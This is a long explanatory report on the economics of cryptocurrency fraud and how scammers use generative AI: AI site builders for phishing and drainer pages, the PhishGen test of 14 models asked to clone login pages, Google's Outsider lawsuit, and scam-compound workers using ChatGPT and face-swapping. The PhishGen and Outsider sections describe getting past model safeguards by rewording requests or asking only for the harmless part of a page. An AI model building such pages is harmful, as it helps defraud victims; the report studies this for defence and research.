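# Generative AI and the scale of cryptocurrency fraud

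## How a cryptocurrency fraud operation makes money

In cryptocurrency fraud, a thief tricks victims into sending digital money or giving up control of it. Some thieves work alone, while others work in syndicates with offices, personnel departments and thousands of workers. The most costly form is the fake cryptocurrency investment. *Pig-Butchering Scams and the Limits and Promise of Civil Forfeiture* (Berger, 2026) cites FBI figures showing that Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to these fake investments in 2025.

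Many of these groups now use generative AI, meaning software that produces text, code, images, voice or video on request, but they did not need it to get started. Chinese crime groups first ran fake-investment schemes against people inside China and expanded them worldwide during the pandemic, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, in its *Complaint in Forfeiture* (2025). Losses reported to the FBI for 2022 already exceeded two billion dollars, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Whether AI increases the scale of the fraud depends on which part of the operation it changes.

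### Wallets, keys and stablecoins

A cryptocurrency consists of digital tokens. A network of computers maintains a blockchain, a public ledger of every transfer, which records who controls the tokens. A wallet address works like an account number on that ledger. Each address has a private key, a secret number that works like a password, and anyone who has the key can take the tokens. Wallet software stores the keys. People who do not want to manage keys can leave their tokens with an exchange, a company that sells cryptocurrency for ordinary money and holds it for customers.

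Cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse because no bank can recall them and only the holder of the receiving address's private key can send the money back. Tracing them is much easier, since anyone can read the ledger and follow the money from address to address. But a Secret Service agent explains in an affidavit attached to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025) that the ledger does not record names. Investigators therefore have to connect an address to a person by other means.

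Fraudsters mostly collect payment in stablecoins, tokens whose issuer ties their value to an ordinary currency. The most important stablecoin in cryptocurrency fraud is USDT, which Tether Limited keeps close to one US dollar. Stablecoins protect fraudsters from bitcoin's price swings, but the issuer can freeze the tokens at an address, destroy them and issue replacements to the police.

A Missouri case shows how much the amount that can be seized depends on timing. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Missouri's *Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025), one victim sent about $625,000 in three payments early in 2025. On 12 March the thieves moved all of it at once, and within minutes they had swapped it into USDT on a different blockchain and sent it to a collecting address. The money could still be traced after the swaps, but the thieves had moved that victim's money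 out of the collecting address by early April, before Tether froze it, while another victim's $142,000 was still there. The address received 8.66 million USDT in eleven months, of which 1.2 million, about 14%, remained to seize.

### The main kinds of fraud

In romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, fraudsters build affection or friendship with a victim over weeks and then steer the victim to a fake investment. They usually present the investment on a fake trading platform, a site or app that shows invented profits while the deposits go to the fraudsters.

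Impersonation is quicker. The fraudster poses as a company, an official or an employer and relies on fear or hope instead of affection. In a case from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, a man in Elyria saw a pop-up window with a number to call about a computer fault. He was then told that his retirement account was compromised and that his savings were being moved abroad. Job scammers pose as recruiters from well-known companies. *Anansi* (2026) classes them as a branch of pig butchering. Much impersonation runs on phishing kits, ready-made software for setting up many imitation sites from templates. Jacqueline Burns Koven of Chainalysis, a blockchain tracing company, described one kit, Lighthouse, to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026). Its Chinese-language vendor offers hundreds of templates and takes payment in cryptocurrency.

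A wallet drainer is code on a web page, often a copy of a real cryptocurrency service, that prompts visitors to connect a wallet and approve a request. The request looks routine but authorises a transfer to the thief, who needs neither a conversation with the victim nor the victim's private key. The thief can take only what the wallet holds, whereas a romance-baiting victim can go on to empty a pension or borrow.

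### One case, from the first text to the last fee

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) divides romance-baiting into three stages called hook (first contact), line (trust-building) and sinker (extraction). The Ohio complaint describes how a woman it calls A.H. went through each stage. Its claims, like those in the other forfeiture complaints cited here, are allegations.

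In November 2023 A.H. answered a text from an unknown number. "Wrong number" messages like this are one of several common openings. Acharya and Holz (2024), in *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, examined 2,570 accounts from public abuse databases, of which 1,593 named the place of first contact. WhatsApp was the most common, with 508, followed by Instagram, Telegram and Facebook with about 200 each. Tinder had 95. Workers also screen targets during these first exchanges. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to find out a target's job, family background and investment experience, and the scam team then decided whether to continue.

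A.H. and her new friend, who she believed lived in Seattle, wrote to each other about hobbies and religion. The complaint does not record when their conversation turned to money. In the victims' stories that Acharya and Holz found on YouTube, this stage typically took three to eight weeks in cryptocurrency investment scams and two to four months when a romance led to the investment.

Then the friend suggested investing. A.H. opened an account at Crypto.com, a genuine exchange, bought $250,000 of cryptocurrency and sent it to an address he gave her. He also pressed her into taking a "loan" of $190,000, which existed only as a number on the platform. When her balance appeared to have passed $1 million, she tried to withdraw. She paid $174,406 to "release" the funds, then $238,946 in handling fees for "suspicious activity" and "long-term retention costs". The next demand was for $300,000 to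 raise a credit score from 85% to 100%, at $20,000 a point. By then she had no money left, and the friend demanded that she repay the fake loan and threatened her friends and family.

She lost $663,352, and 62% of that was fees. Someone who looked only at her "investment" would have missed most of the fraudsters' income.

The complaint mentions no early withdrawal by A.H., but in many cases an early withdrawal persuades a cautious victim to deposit much more. One of the Missouri victims put in $2,000, saw the displayed balance grow to $21,000, and was allowed to withdraw all of it. The victim then invested more, saw a balance of about $2 million, and paid $200,000 in "taxes" to get access to it. The victim recognised the fraud only when the fraudsters demanded a further $200,000 as a "penalty".

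Fees also drive some victims away. B.D., a Michigan man in the Ohio complaint, tested the platform with a small withdrawal and invested more when it succeeded. When he was later told to pay $4,060 in tax, he asked how a foreign company would pass the money to the US tax authority. Nobody could tell him, and he stopped, having lost about $12,000. Acharya and Holz found 1,175 accounts that described the fraudsters' method, and 275 of these mentioned withdrawal fees. The true share is probably higher, because people leave things out of short complaints.

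### Who does the work

Much of this work takes place in scam compounds, guarded sites where many of the workers have been trafficked. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. A compound can house several "companies", each with divisions for particular frauds.

The researchers mapped the staff of one division in Myanmar, which had about 300 people, using floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by personnel officers. About 260 people, or 87%, worked on contact and trust-building. The other 40 or so ran the extraction stage, the laundering, the technical systems and the division itself. The paper's abstract applies the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but data from one division can't support that claim. The evidence for the split of duties is much stronger. Insiders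 across the interviews said that junior workers had to hand a victim over once trust was secure, because managers would not risk weeks of work by letting an unskilled worker close the deal.

Junior workers follow scripts and playbooks to meet quotas, and those who fall short face violence. Their employers charge them inflated prices for basic amenities, and one insider received a bill for "breathing seaside air". The resulting debt, along with guards, keeps workers from leaving.

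Equipment costs little by comparison. A trafficking victim in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, heard from a team leader that a replica trading platform, with its source code, cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. This is one person's second-hand report, but if it is even roughly right, the website was a minor expense. Identities for social media profiles cost $70 to $100 each.

### Where operations buy the rest

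A gang does not have to produce any of this itself. Guarantee marketplaces are online markets, usually on the messaging app Telegram, that hold payments or deposits as security for deals between criminal suppliers and buyers. Tom Robinson, co-founder of the tracing company Elliptic, describes them in RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* (2026). Each merchant posts a deposit that the marketplace can use to compensate a customer whose order never arrives, so strangers can trade even though they could never sue one another.

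Merchants sell personal data on possible victims, social media accounts, fake investment sites and money laundering services. Koven adds web hosting, face-altering technology and AI software to the list. Some merchants also sell tasers and electrified shackles for use on the workers. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for the District of Columbia, said there was also evidence that one marketplace, Xinbi Guarantee, recruited trafficking victims for compounds, according to Fox Business' *Pirro targets illicit Chinese-language marketplace accused of defrauding Americans*.

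The largest of these markets, Huione Guarantee, handled at least $31 billion before Telegram banned thousands of its channels in May 2025. Merchants moved to Tudou Guarantee, which handled another $14.6 billion and closed in early 2026, and to Xinbi. Xinbi had processed over $24 billion by September 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*, which announced sanctions against it. Reddick (2026) reports in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* that it had more than 4,600 vendors at the time. These sums include money laundered through the markets, so they are a poor measure of what fraudsters spend on tools, but they do show that a new gang can rent most of what an established one has.

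### What it means for a fraud to scale

An operation's income is the product of three numbers:

**revenue = people contacted × share who pay × average total paid**

A cryptocurrency fraud operation's revenue is the number of victims who pay multiplied by the average amount each one loses. That amount includes fees but excludes whatever the victim got back in early withdrawals. The operation scales when its revenue grows faster than its costs, which are mainly labour, sites and accounts, and laundering.

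The same formula applies to the other frauds. For a wallet drainer, the people contacted are the visitors to the page, and the average total is what their wallets held. In romance-baiting, junior workers produce the first two numbers and senior staff work on the third.

Real values for the first two are hard to find. Court cases give some evidence of the third. *Ohio Woman Loses Life Savings in Cryptocurrency Investment Scam*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, reports that the 33 victims the FBI had identified in the Ohio investigation lost about $4.9 million, an average of nearly $150,000 each. Prosecutors tend to pursue large losses, so the usual figure is probably lower.

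A hypothetical team of 30 workers contacts 60,000 people a month. One in 2,000 pays, and these 30 victims pay an average of $40,000 each, for a total of $1.2 million. All the numbers in this example and in the table are invented.

| Invented change | Term it alters | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1,200,000 |
| AI translation opens new countries: 90,000 people contacted | People contacted | $1,800,000 |
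| AI-drafted replies are more convincing: 0.06% pay instead of 0.05% | Share who pay | $1,440,000 |
| Face-swapped video calls keep victims paying: $44,000 each | Average total paid | $1,320,000 |
| All of these together | All three | $2,376,000 |

Because the terms multiply, gains of 50%, 20% and 10% together almost double the revenue.

Suppose the original team spends $45,000 a month on workers and $15,000 on sites and accounts, and pays launderers 10% of revenue, or $120,000. That rate is broadly consistent with the Secret Service affidavit, which gives 9–10% as a frequent charge among illicit exchangers, compared with as little as 1–2% at registered ones. The team keeps $1,020,000. If AI made its websites free, profit would rise by 1.5%. Replacing half the workers at no cost would add 2.2%. These savings alone make little difference to profit. AI would matter more if cheap sites kept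 the fraud running after a takedown or cheap labour let the team hold more conversations.

If translation brings in 30,000 more people but the same 30 workers answer them all, each target gets less attention. If the share who pay then falls from one in 2,000 to one in 3,000, revenue returns to $1.2 million. Blockchain tracing cannot show which of these changes has occurred in a real operation. It reveals the amount and number of payments, but not how many people received a message and never paid.

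## Making fake trading sites and wallet-draining pages with AI

Nearly every cryptocurrency fraud needs a website, though websites are a small part of a fraud operation's budget. Thieves now make some of these sites with AI site builders, which turn a written description into a website. Security companies have caught enough of them to leave no doubt that this happens. It is less clear how much thieves gain from it, because they could already buy working copies of such sites cheaply.

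### What the site has to do

A fraudulent site has to look convincing, especially when it imitates a known brand. Many fake trading platforms have invented names, so they only need to look like trading sites in general.

The page also needs working software behind it. A phishing page needs a form that records what visitors type and sends it to the thief. A wallet drainer needs a button that connects to the visitor's wallet and code that creates the transfer request. A fake trading platform needs the most: user accounts, price charts, a balance that staff can raise at will, and a withdrawal page that lets a small sum through and later demands fees. The site also needs hosting (a server and a web address) and a payment route, which in these frauds is a wallet address and launderers to move the money it receives.

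AI site builders supply the appearance, usually the hosting, and often much of the software, but fraudsters must arrange the payment route themselves. *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, by the email security company Proofpoint, describes one such builder, Lovable, which creates a site from a written request and hosts it on Lovable's own domain. Free users get five requests a day, and paying customers can use their own web address and remove the badge that identifies the builder. Proofpoint's researchers needed only one or two requests to get a complete phishing site, including the code that handles the stolen data.

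### Lovable and v0 in real campaigns

In June 2025 thieves posing as Aave, a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency, sent nearly 10,000 emails. The links led to an Aave-branded page made with the AI website builder Lovable. That page redirected visitors to a second fake Aave site, which asked them to connect a wallet. Proofpoint judged that the second site was probably a wallet drainer but reported no losses. It did not identify the tool used to build that site, so the only known use of AI in the campaign was to make the first page.

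A much larger campaign in February 2025 had the same structure. The attackers sent hundreds of thousands of messages, which reached more than 5,000 organisations. The Lovable page showed visitors a captcha, a simple sum to prove they were human, then passed them to a fake Microsoft sign-in page that ran on Tycoon, a commercial phishing kit. Trend Micro, another security company, explains that automated scanners detect only the harmless captcha and miss the phishing page behind it, while human visitors take the captcha for a routine check.

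Trend Micro counted 52 fake captcha pages on the hosting service Vercel, 43 on Lovable and 3 on Netlify. Vercel and Netlify also host hand-written sites, so the pages found there may not have been written by AI. A fake captcha that redirects visitors is also easy to program by hand. Free hosting on a reputable domain may have helped the thieves more than AI did with these pages.

A third campaign, which sent nearly 3,500 messages imitating the delivery company UPS, used a phishing site built entirely with Lovable. The site collected personal information, card details and the codes that banks send by text message, and posted them to a Telegram channel. Its maker had used a free account, which made the project public, so anyone could copy it for free and type a request to change the brand and the destination of the stolen data. Lovable removed the site after Proofpoint reported it.

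From February 2025, Proofpoint flagged tens of thousands of Lovable web addresses as threats each month. Many of the suspicious sites its researchers looked at involved cryptocurrency, though it did not publish the percentage.

Vercel also makes an AI builder called v0. De la Hoz reported in *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (2025) that thieves used it to copy the sign-in pages of several brands, including a customer of the login company Okta. They hosted the copied logos on Vercel's servers too, so that everything on the page came from one trusted source. Okta's researchers also made such copies with v0. De la Hoz found other phishing sites on Vercel that posed as cryptocurrency companies, but she did not attribute them to v0.

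Lovable took down a cluster of hundreds of phishing domains within a week. It says that in July 2025 it introduced a filter that checks requests as users type them and a daily automated scan of published sites. It also promised measures against suspicious accounts for that autumn. Vercel restricted access to the sites Okta had identified and worked with Okta on ways to report others. De la Hoz mentions no new limit on what v0 would build. Vendors also cannot filter what people do with the free clones of v0 that, as she points out, are available on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

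### Testing the builders after the safeguards

Before Lovable added its filters, the browser security company Guardio Labs compared it with ChatGPT and Claude in *VibeScamming* (2025), a test of how well AI tools resist a novice scammer. Proofpoint cites the test as showing that Lovable was very easy to abuse. The obvious next step was to repeat the test after July.

The evidence from after July is weaker. SC Media's *Illicit activity powered by Lovable website builder abuse on the rise* presents the abuse as growing despite the new protections, but its examples come from Proofpoint, which dated most of the campaigns to February through June, before the filters existed.

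Rubín, Kramár and Zíka (2025), who work for Gen Digital, the company behind Norton antivirus, published their own trial in *VibeScams* in October 2025. Using only free versions of several builders, they made pages resembling the cryptocurrency exchanges Coinbase and Binance. They had a chatbot write the requests, pasted them in, and in most cases changed nothing afterwards. The results were only designs, with no working code behind the forms. Working functions often require a paid subscription, although a user can also download the design and have another model add the code. The trial shows that some builders would still imitate an exchange, but it doesn't show whether Lovable's filter works, because Rubín and colleagues do not name the builders they tested.

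From January through August 2025, Gen blocked about 140,000 malicious sites made with AI builders, roughly 580 a day. About a quarter of them imitated exchanges and wallets or promoted cryptocurrency investments. The count probably overstates the role of AI, because Gen's examples include addresses at Webflow and Squarespace, where people built sites by hand for years before those companies added AI. Gen also reports that it protected nearly 190,000 customers from these sites, fewer than 1.4 per site. Its customers are a small part of the public, but the ratio suggests that many of the sites reached very few people.

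### The PhishGen experiment

*PHISHGEN*, by Ji, Kim and colleagues (October 2026), is the most thorough test so far of how often AI-made pages work. The researchers sent 30,192 requests to 14 models for copies of the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo. The models included commercial models such as GPT-5, freely downloadable models such as Qwen 3, and four "uncensored" models whose makers had removed the safeguards. The researchers then loaded each page, typed in made-up passwords, submitted the form and checked whether the code had saved them.

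The models answered 29,217 requests, or 96.8%. Of these answers, 28,121 displayed as proper web pages, and 10,889 of those pages, or 38.7%, captured and stored the password. Sixty-one paid volunteers rated how closely a sample of the pages resembled the originals, from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"), and the average rating was 2.02.

The results vary widely around the averages. The table shows the four best-known models alongside 64 real phishing kits that imitate the same brands. Totals are the sum of the paper's results for each brand.

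| | Requests answered | Likeness (1–5) | Pages with a recognisable logo | Pages that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.3% | 3.05 | 64.2% | 89.7% |
| Llama 4 | 99.9% | 2.36 | 31.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 99.2% | 2.94 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5 | 81.2% | 2.20 | 5.1% | 33.6% |
| All 14 models | 96.8% | 2.02 | 18.2% | 38.7% |
| 64 real kits | – | – | 42.2% | 57.8% |

The uncensored models almost never refused, but they built poor pages. Their success rate rarely passed 45%, even when the request openly mentioned phishing. A thief would get better results from a mainstream model, even though it sometimes refuses.

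GPT-5 was the most reluctant model. It refused 19% of requests, and refused more often for PayPal and Wells Fargo than for Amazon and Facebook. When it did answer, it usually produced a generic login page, and fewer than one page in ten contained the brand's name. Hundreds of its pages sent the visitor to another address without recording the password. Ji and colleagues suggest this may be a way of leaving out the harmful part. Counting only outright refusals therefore makes GPT-5 look more compliant than it was.

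The overall refusal rate of 3.2% reflects how models treat disguised requests, and they might refuse undisguised ones more often. The researchers reworded many of their requests to get past safeguards, and they left out the word "phishing" except in a separate set for the uncensored models. Copying a famous login page is also a common exercise for people learning web design, so a request to do it can look harmless.

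Ji and colleagues conclude that three models beat the real kits, whose success rate was 57.8%. That comparison favors the models because it counts 13 of the 64 kits as failures when they could not be checked, because they had no address yet for receiving stolen data. Those kits may work once a buyer sets them up. Excluding them raises the kits' success rate to 73% (37 of 51), just above Gemini's but still below those of GPT-4.1 and Llama 4.

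The experiment may also understate what a thief could do. The researchers never edited the code by hand, whereas a thief with a little knowledge would. The volunteers saw each page beside the original, but a victim sees only the copy. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August, so the experiment tested models well behind those on sale when the paper appeared. Current models should make fewer coding mistakes, though they may refuse more requests. However, the researchers reached their success rates only after setting aside 9,383 unsatisfactory pages, refining the requests and generating the pages again.

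The experiment included no cryptocurrency brand and no trading platform. A trading platform has to keep accounts and balances consistent for months, whereas a login page only has to store one password. Even so, storing data was where the models failed most. In 41% of the failures, the page appeared to accept the password but never saved it. The success rates for login pages therefore probably overstate how well the same models would have built a trading platform from scratch. Stronger models will have closed much of that gap, and a fraudster can avoid building a platform by buying a finished one.

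### Google's case against Outsider

Some criminals combine phishing kits with AI models. On 12 June 2026, Google sued a group it calls the Outsider Enterprise in federal court in Manhattan. Google alleges that the China-based group sells a phishing kit named Outsider and teaches customers to use AI with it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026), the suit is Google's first legal action over the alleged use of Gemini, its own AI model, in scams against US consumers.

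The kit comes with more than 290 ready-made templates, so most customers don't need AI. Google alleges that the group's tutorials show customers how to get Gemini or another model to write a page the kit lacks, such as one for redeeming gift points. The request looks like ordinary programming work. The customer then pastes the code into Outsider, which turns the page into one that steals data. Google claims that members can make "convincing duplicates of virtually any legitimate website in minutes".

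If the allegation is right, the model writes only the harmless part of the site, as was also the case with the Lovable page in the Aave campaign. A safeguard that checks requests for signs of theft would detect little in either case, and this may be a bigger obstacle for AI companies than the wording tricks in the PhishGen experiment.

The figures in the case are large, but they do not measure the use of AI. Google says it detected 1.59 million web addresses linked to Outsider in five months, which the Washington Examiner and others reported as more than a million scam websites. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*, which does not mention Gemini, gives the number of fake websites as 9,000, which works out at over 170 addresses per site.

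Estimates of the losses also differ widely. Google puts them in the millions. The FBI, which seized Outsider's domains at the same time, puts them at $1.9 billion since July 2023, according to CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses*. The FBI linked the kit to nearly 3.9 million stolen cards, or about $490 a card, so its figure looks like an estimate based on the number of cards. None of these totals separates pages made with AI from pages made with the kit's own templates. Outsider also isn't mainly a cryptocurrency fraud, since its customers are after cards and bank logins. Its closest connection to cryptocurrency is that the group took payment in USDT, of which the FBI seized about $100,000.

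Google says it does not know the defendants' real names. The court issued a temporary restraining order against them on the day of the filing, according to ChatAI's *Google Sues Chinese Phishing Group for Using Gemini AI* (2026), an AI-assisted rewrite of another outlet's report. Courts can grant such orders before the defendants have responded, so the claims about Gemini remain allegations.

### What AI improves on a $200 copy

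Scammers can also buy fake sites ready-made, which is the older method. Gressel and colleagues report second-hand that a copied trading platform cost a little over $200. Kits cost about the same. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one kit, Outsider, cost $88 a week or $200 a month.

| Source of the site | Price | What the fraudster gets |
|---|---|---|
| Copied trading platform (Gressel and colleagues) | A little over $200 | A replica platform with its source code |
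| Outsider kit (The Hacker News) | $88 a week or $200 a month | Over 290 templates, data capture and campaign statistics |
| AI site builder (Rubín and colleagues) | Free to $500 a month | A design, often with hosting; working functions may cost extra |
| One login page from a commercial model (Ji and colleagues) | $0.002 with Gemini, $0.71 with GPT-5 | Code for one page, with no hosting |

The money AI saves a fraudster is the easiest gain to measure, and it is tiny. Each working page cost less than a cent from Gemini and between two and three dollars from GPT-5, because GPT-5 failed so often. But replacing a $200 platform with a free one saves only 0.03% of what A.H., the woman in the Ohio case, lost.

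Ji and colleagues also timed the AI models. Gemini took 22 seconds a page, GPT-5 took 93 seconds, and the slowest uncensored model took six minutes. Nobody in these studies timed a person setting up a kit or a copied platform. Kits are designed for quick setup, so AI probably saves little time when a brand already has a template. It could save considerable time when a brand has no template, or when the kit supports a language poorly. Rubín and colleagues found a fake technical-support page in German that someone had apparently made by giving a builder a screenshot of an older scam.

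The case that AI reduces the skill needed to make these pages is stronger. In the PhishGen experiment, the models produced thousands of working pages without anyone editing the code. But security researchers wrote the prompts. A fair test would give beginners either a model or a kit and compare the results. Kits had already removed most of the need to program, and AI extends that to pages no kit author has prepared.

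Defenders can find copies of a known page by their appearance, so it matters how much AI-generated pages look alike. Ji and colleagues found that 73% of the AI-generated pages fell into the largest group of look-alikes for their model and brand, compared with 20% for the real kits. The comparison is uneven because the researchers asked each model for the same page hundreds of times, while the 64 kits were separate packages. In practice, thieves reuse kits, and Ji and colleagues cite earlier research in which the average kit appeared on about 47 domains. A thief who asked AI for a new page for each domain might get more variety than by reusing a kit, but nobody has measured this.

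AI pages did escape one detector more often than the kits did. Phishpedia, a program that looks for brand logos in screenshots, flagged 15.5% of the AI pages and 53.1% of the kits, mainly because most of the AI pages lacked a proper logo. The volunteers also often mentioned missing or broken logos when they explained their scores. When GPT-4.1 did reproduce the Amazon and Facebook logos, its pages were more likely to convince a person, but Phishpedia caught more than 85% of them.

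Showing that AI-made sites raise revenue would require comparing the share of visitors who pay on an AI-made site with the share who pay on a copied one, and that data is missing. The difference may be slight in romance-baiting, because the victim trusts the person who recommended the platform. Appearance should matter more for drainer pages, where visitors have no such recommendation to rely on.

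### A loss of nearly $800,000 and an unidentified tool

In March 2025, a stranger on WhatsApp encouraged a retired man in Gwinnett County, Georgia, to trade cryptocurrency. He and his wife lost nearly $800,000, which they discovered in early June when he tried to make a larger withdrawal and failed. According to the local television station FOX 5, police told the couple that the false figures in his account came from a "ghost site" made with AI.

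The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, now includes the case as *Incident 1681*. The entry's editor notes that nobody has identified the AI tool or its developer and that other outlets described the technology in broader terms. The entry still lists unnamed "generative AI developers" among the parties allegedly involved.

A site that shows a false balance is just a fake trading platform. A.H. also used one, and the Ohio complaint does not attribute it to AI. The police in Georgia may have had evidence they did not share, but what they reportedly described does not require AI.

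Better evidence that a page was made with AI could include an address on an AI site builder's domain or, stronger still, the builder's account records. The code may also help. Ji and colleagues found that kits often contain outdated styling instructions from the old pages they copy, which models almost never write, while AI-written pages tend to have rounded corners and shadows around their forms. So far they have tested these clues only on pages they generated themselves and on their 64 kits. The clues would be less reliable if a fraudster edited an AI page or asked a model to touch up a stolen one.

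### AI as bait

Some scams advertise trading bots or investment platforms that supposedly use AI to beat the market, but they don't need any AI to work. Claiming to use AI gives fraudsters a modern-sounding reason for high, steady returns and an excuse for not explaining how they arise.

Among cryptocurrency scams with active domains, 17% claim to sell AI products, according to *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) by TRM Labs, a blockchain tracing company. AI is the third most common kind of offer, behind foreign-exchange trading and fake exchanges. The figure is a share of the number of scams, not of the money lost, and it excludes frauds that have no website.

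TRM counts AI-branded lures, along with deepfakes and chatbots, when it measures how many scam reports involve AI. A site that advertises a fake AI trading bot can therefore add to the apparent growth of AI-enabled fraud even if its operators have never used AI, because the bot can run on the same $200 platform as any other fake investment.

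## Writing and translating messages to victims

Most of the labour in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped went into messaging victims. A tool that helps workers write to more victims, or write more convincingly, could matter far more than a free website. Former workers and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both describe compounds where staff use AI for this work. It is less clear how much of the writing AI does. TRM Labs goes further than either source, stating that AI chat has replaced workers who followed scripts.

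### A worker's shift

Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, to a scam centre in Myanmar. There he posed online as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and had four days to make each target fall in love with her. In a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people through dozens of profiles while supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons, according to Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026). According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. That is nearly 1,700 a day, so most of them probably got little more than an opening message.

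His targets included a tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina. He reached them using software built on AI models from American companies. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of such tools for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies security threats. Scam workers in Myanmar and the Philippines had described using these tools.

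One of the tools, KT Smart Translation, brings a worker's accounts on 14 social media and messaging platforms into one program and translates messages in more than 100 languages. It relies on four outside services, among them Google Translate and ChatGPT. It also includes a role-play chatbot that runs on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The chatbot stores facts the worker enters about a profession and uses them to suggest replies, so someone with little schooling can pose as a specialist. The program can translate the chat logs into Chinese at any time, which lets Chinese-speaking supervisors check what the worker has written.

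Another tool, SCRM Champion, resembles the software sales teams use to track customers. It covers 15 platforms and uses OpenAI's models to suggest replies or send them automatically. Its makers also planned a system to show whether a colleague had already approached a target. Di Girolamo worked from the programs' code and advertising, which show what the tools can do but not how often workers let the automatic replies run.

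Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) includes an account by Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in the KK Park compound in Myanmar. He described a room of hundreds of forced labourers, many of them using the free version of ChatGPT. Okindo wrote to American estate agents, posing as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer who had made money in cryptocurrency. ChatGPT gave him local expressions to use. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or a town's housing market, he copied the question into the chatbot and used the answer.

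His bosses still supplied the plan, a script that set out a week day by day, including when to discuss property and when to bring up cryptocurrency. Okindo had to keep at least ten conversations going, and the bosses wanted at least two agents a day to deposit money. Reuters could not verify every detail, but an anti-trafficking group involved in his rescue confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds, and his story broadly matched those of about a dozen other forced workers.

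A Burmese man whose captors put him to work on romance scams in 2022 told Reuters that the release of ChatGPT that year transformed his job. He said he could court dozens of people at once with AI-written poems and flirtatious messages, and he thought victims trusted him more. His impression of their trust carries some weight because he saw their replies. The number of conversations is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because Gressel and colleagues describe dozens of simultaneous chats as normal in operations run by human labour.

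### What 34 insiders said about AI

The best evidence on how common these habits are comes from Gressel and colleagues' interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 held or had held more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, smuggler, money launderer or AI specialist. To protect the interviewees, the researchers took detailed notes instead of recording. Two researchers independently sorted the same set of interviews into themes and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The themes are therefore unlikely to reflect one researcher's idiosyncratic reading, but this agreement can't show whether the interviewees remembered correctly.

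The researchers added more questions about AI only in late 2024, so their figures on it come from 34 interviews. All 34 people said ChatGPT was part of daily operations, and 30 mentioned instructions to use it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers also told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. However, Di Girolamo found that one supplier's program for monitoring staff, CloudSeven, can connect to several Chinese models as well as American ones.

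Gressel and colleagues call a group of uses "routine" if at least 75% of the 34 interviewees (26 or more) described it, and "emerging" if fewer than 35% (11 or fewer) did.

| Use of AI | Status | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Routine | The worker pastes in a rough draft and asks for a particular tone |
| Translation | Routine | The worker writes to victims in languages such as Arabic, Spanish or Cantonese |
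| Drafting replies | Routine | The worker pastes in the victim's messages and gets a reply that fits them |
| Face-swapping | Routine | The worker appears with another face in a short video call |
| Varied greetings | Emerging | A model writes many different "wrong number" openings |
| Shared instructions | Emerging | Managers hand out requests to the model that have worked before |
| Parallel chats | Emerging | One worker uses a model to answer several victims at the same time |

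Workers who use ChatGPT to polish or translate messages or to write replies copy the text between its window and their chat with the victim. Some use it to write in a language they don't speak. "I do not speak a single word English," one insider said, adding that ChatGPT was better than Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. Other insiders described bots that sent the first greeting before people took over. None reported a model that handled the whole trust-building stage or the entire scam.

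AI also helps a team keep its story consistent. One company had a "materials team" that made photographs on request, some of them with AI. If a worker told a victim that she was on holiday at the beach, the team could supply a matching picture.

The researchers found their interviewees through anti-trafficking organisations, networks of survivors and contacts from earlier fieldwork. This is a sensible way to reach people who have escaped from armed compounds, but it does not produce a random sample. With a random sample, 34 yes answers out of 34 would make it very likely that more than 90% of workers were in operations that used ChatGPT daily. But several of these interviewees may have come from the same compound and described the same office routine. The sample also probably misses compounds whose workers never reach a charity, and most people who do the work willingly and see no reason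 to talk about it.

Even so, recruitment alone seems unlikely to explain the unanimity. The finding is less precise about how much workers used ChatGPT, because "daily" covers both a worker who translates one awkward sentence and one who lets ChatGPT draft every reply. Gressel and colleagues found through interviews that ChatGPT was a routine work tool in these compounds by 2025, but they did not count messages, so they could not measure what share of the text that victims read came from it.

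### Swapping faces on video calls

A male worker posing as Ella can't show his own face when a victim asks for a video call. Scam operations used to have a stand-in who resembled the persona's photographs take the call. Deepfake software instead replaces the worker's face with the persona's during the call.

One insider told Gressel and colleagues that his all-male team posed as soldiers and kept a laptop with face-swapping software for video calls. Any of them could use it to appear as the same soldier, so the team could use one persona on several victims at once. A Vietnamese worker said her managers sometimes had her pose as Chinese or Japanese, using software that slightly altered her features.

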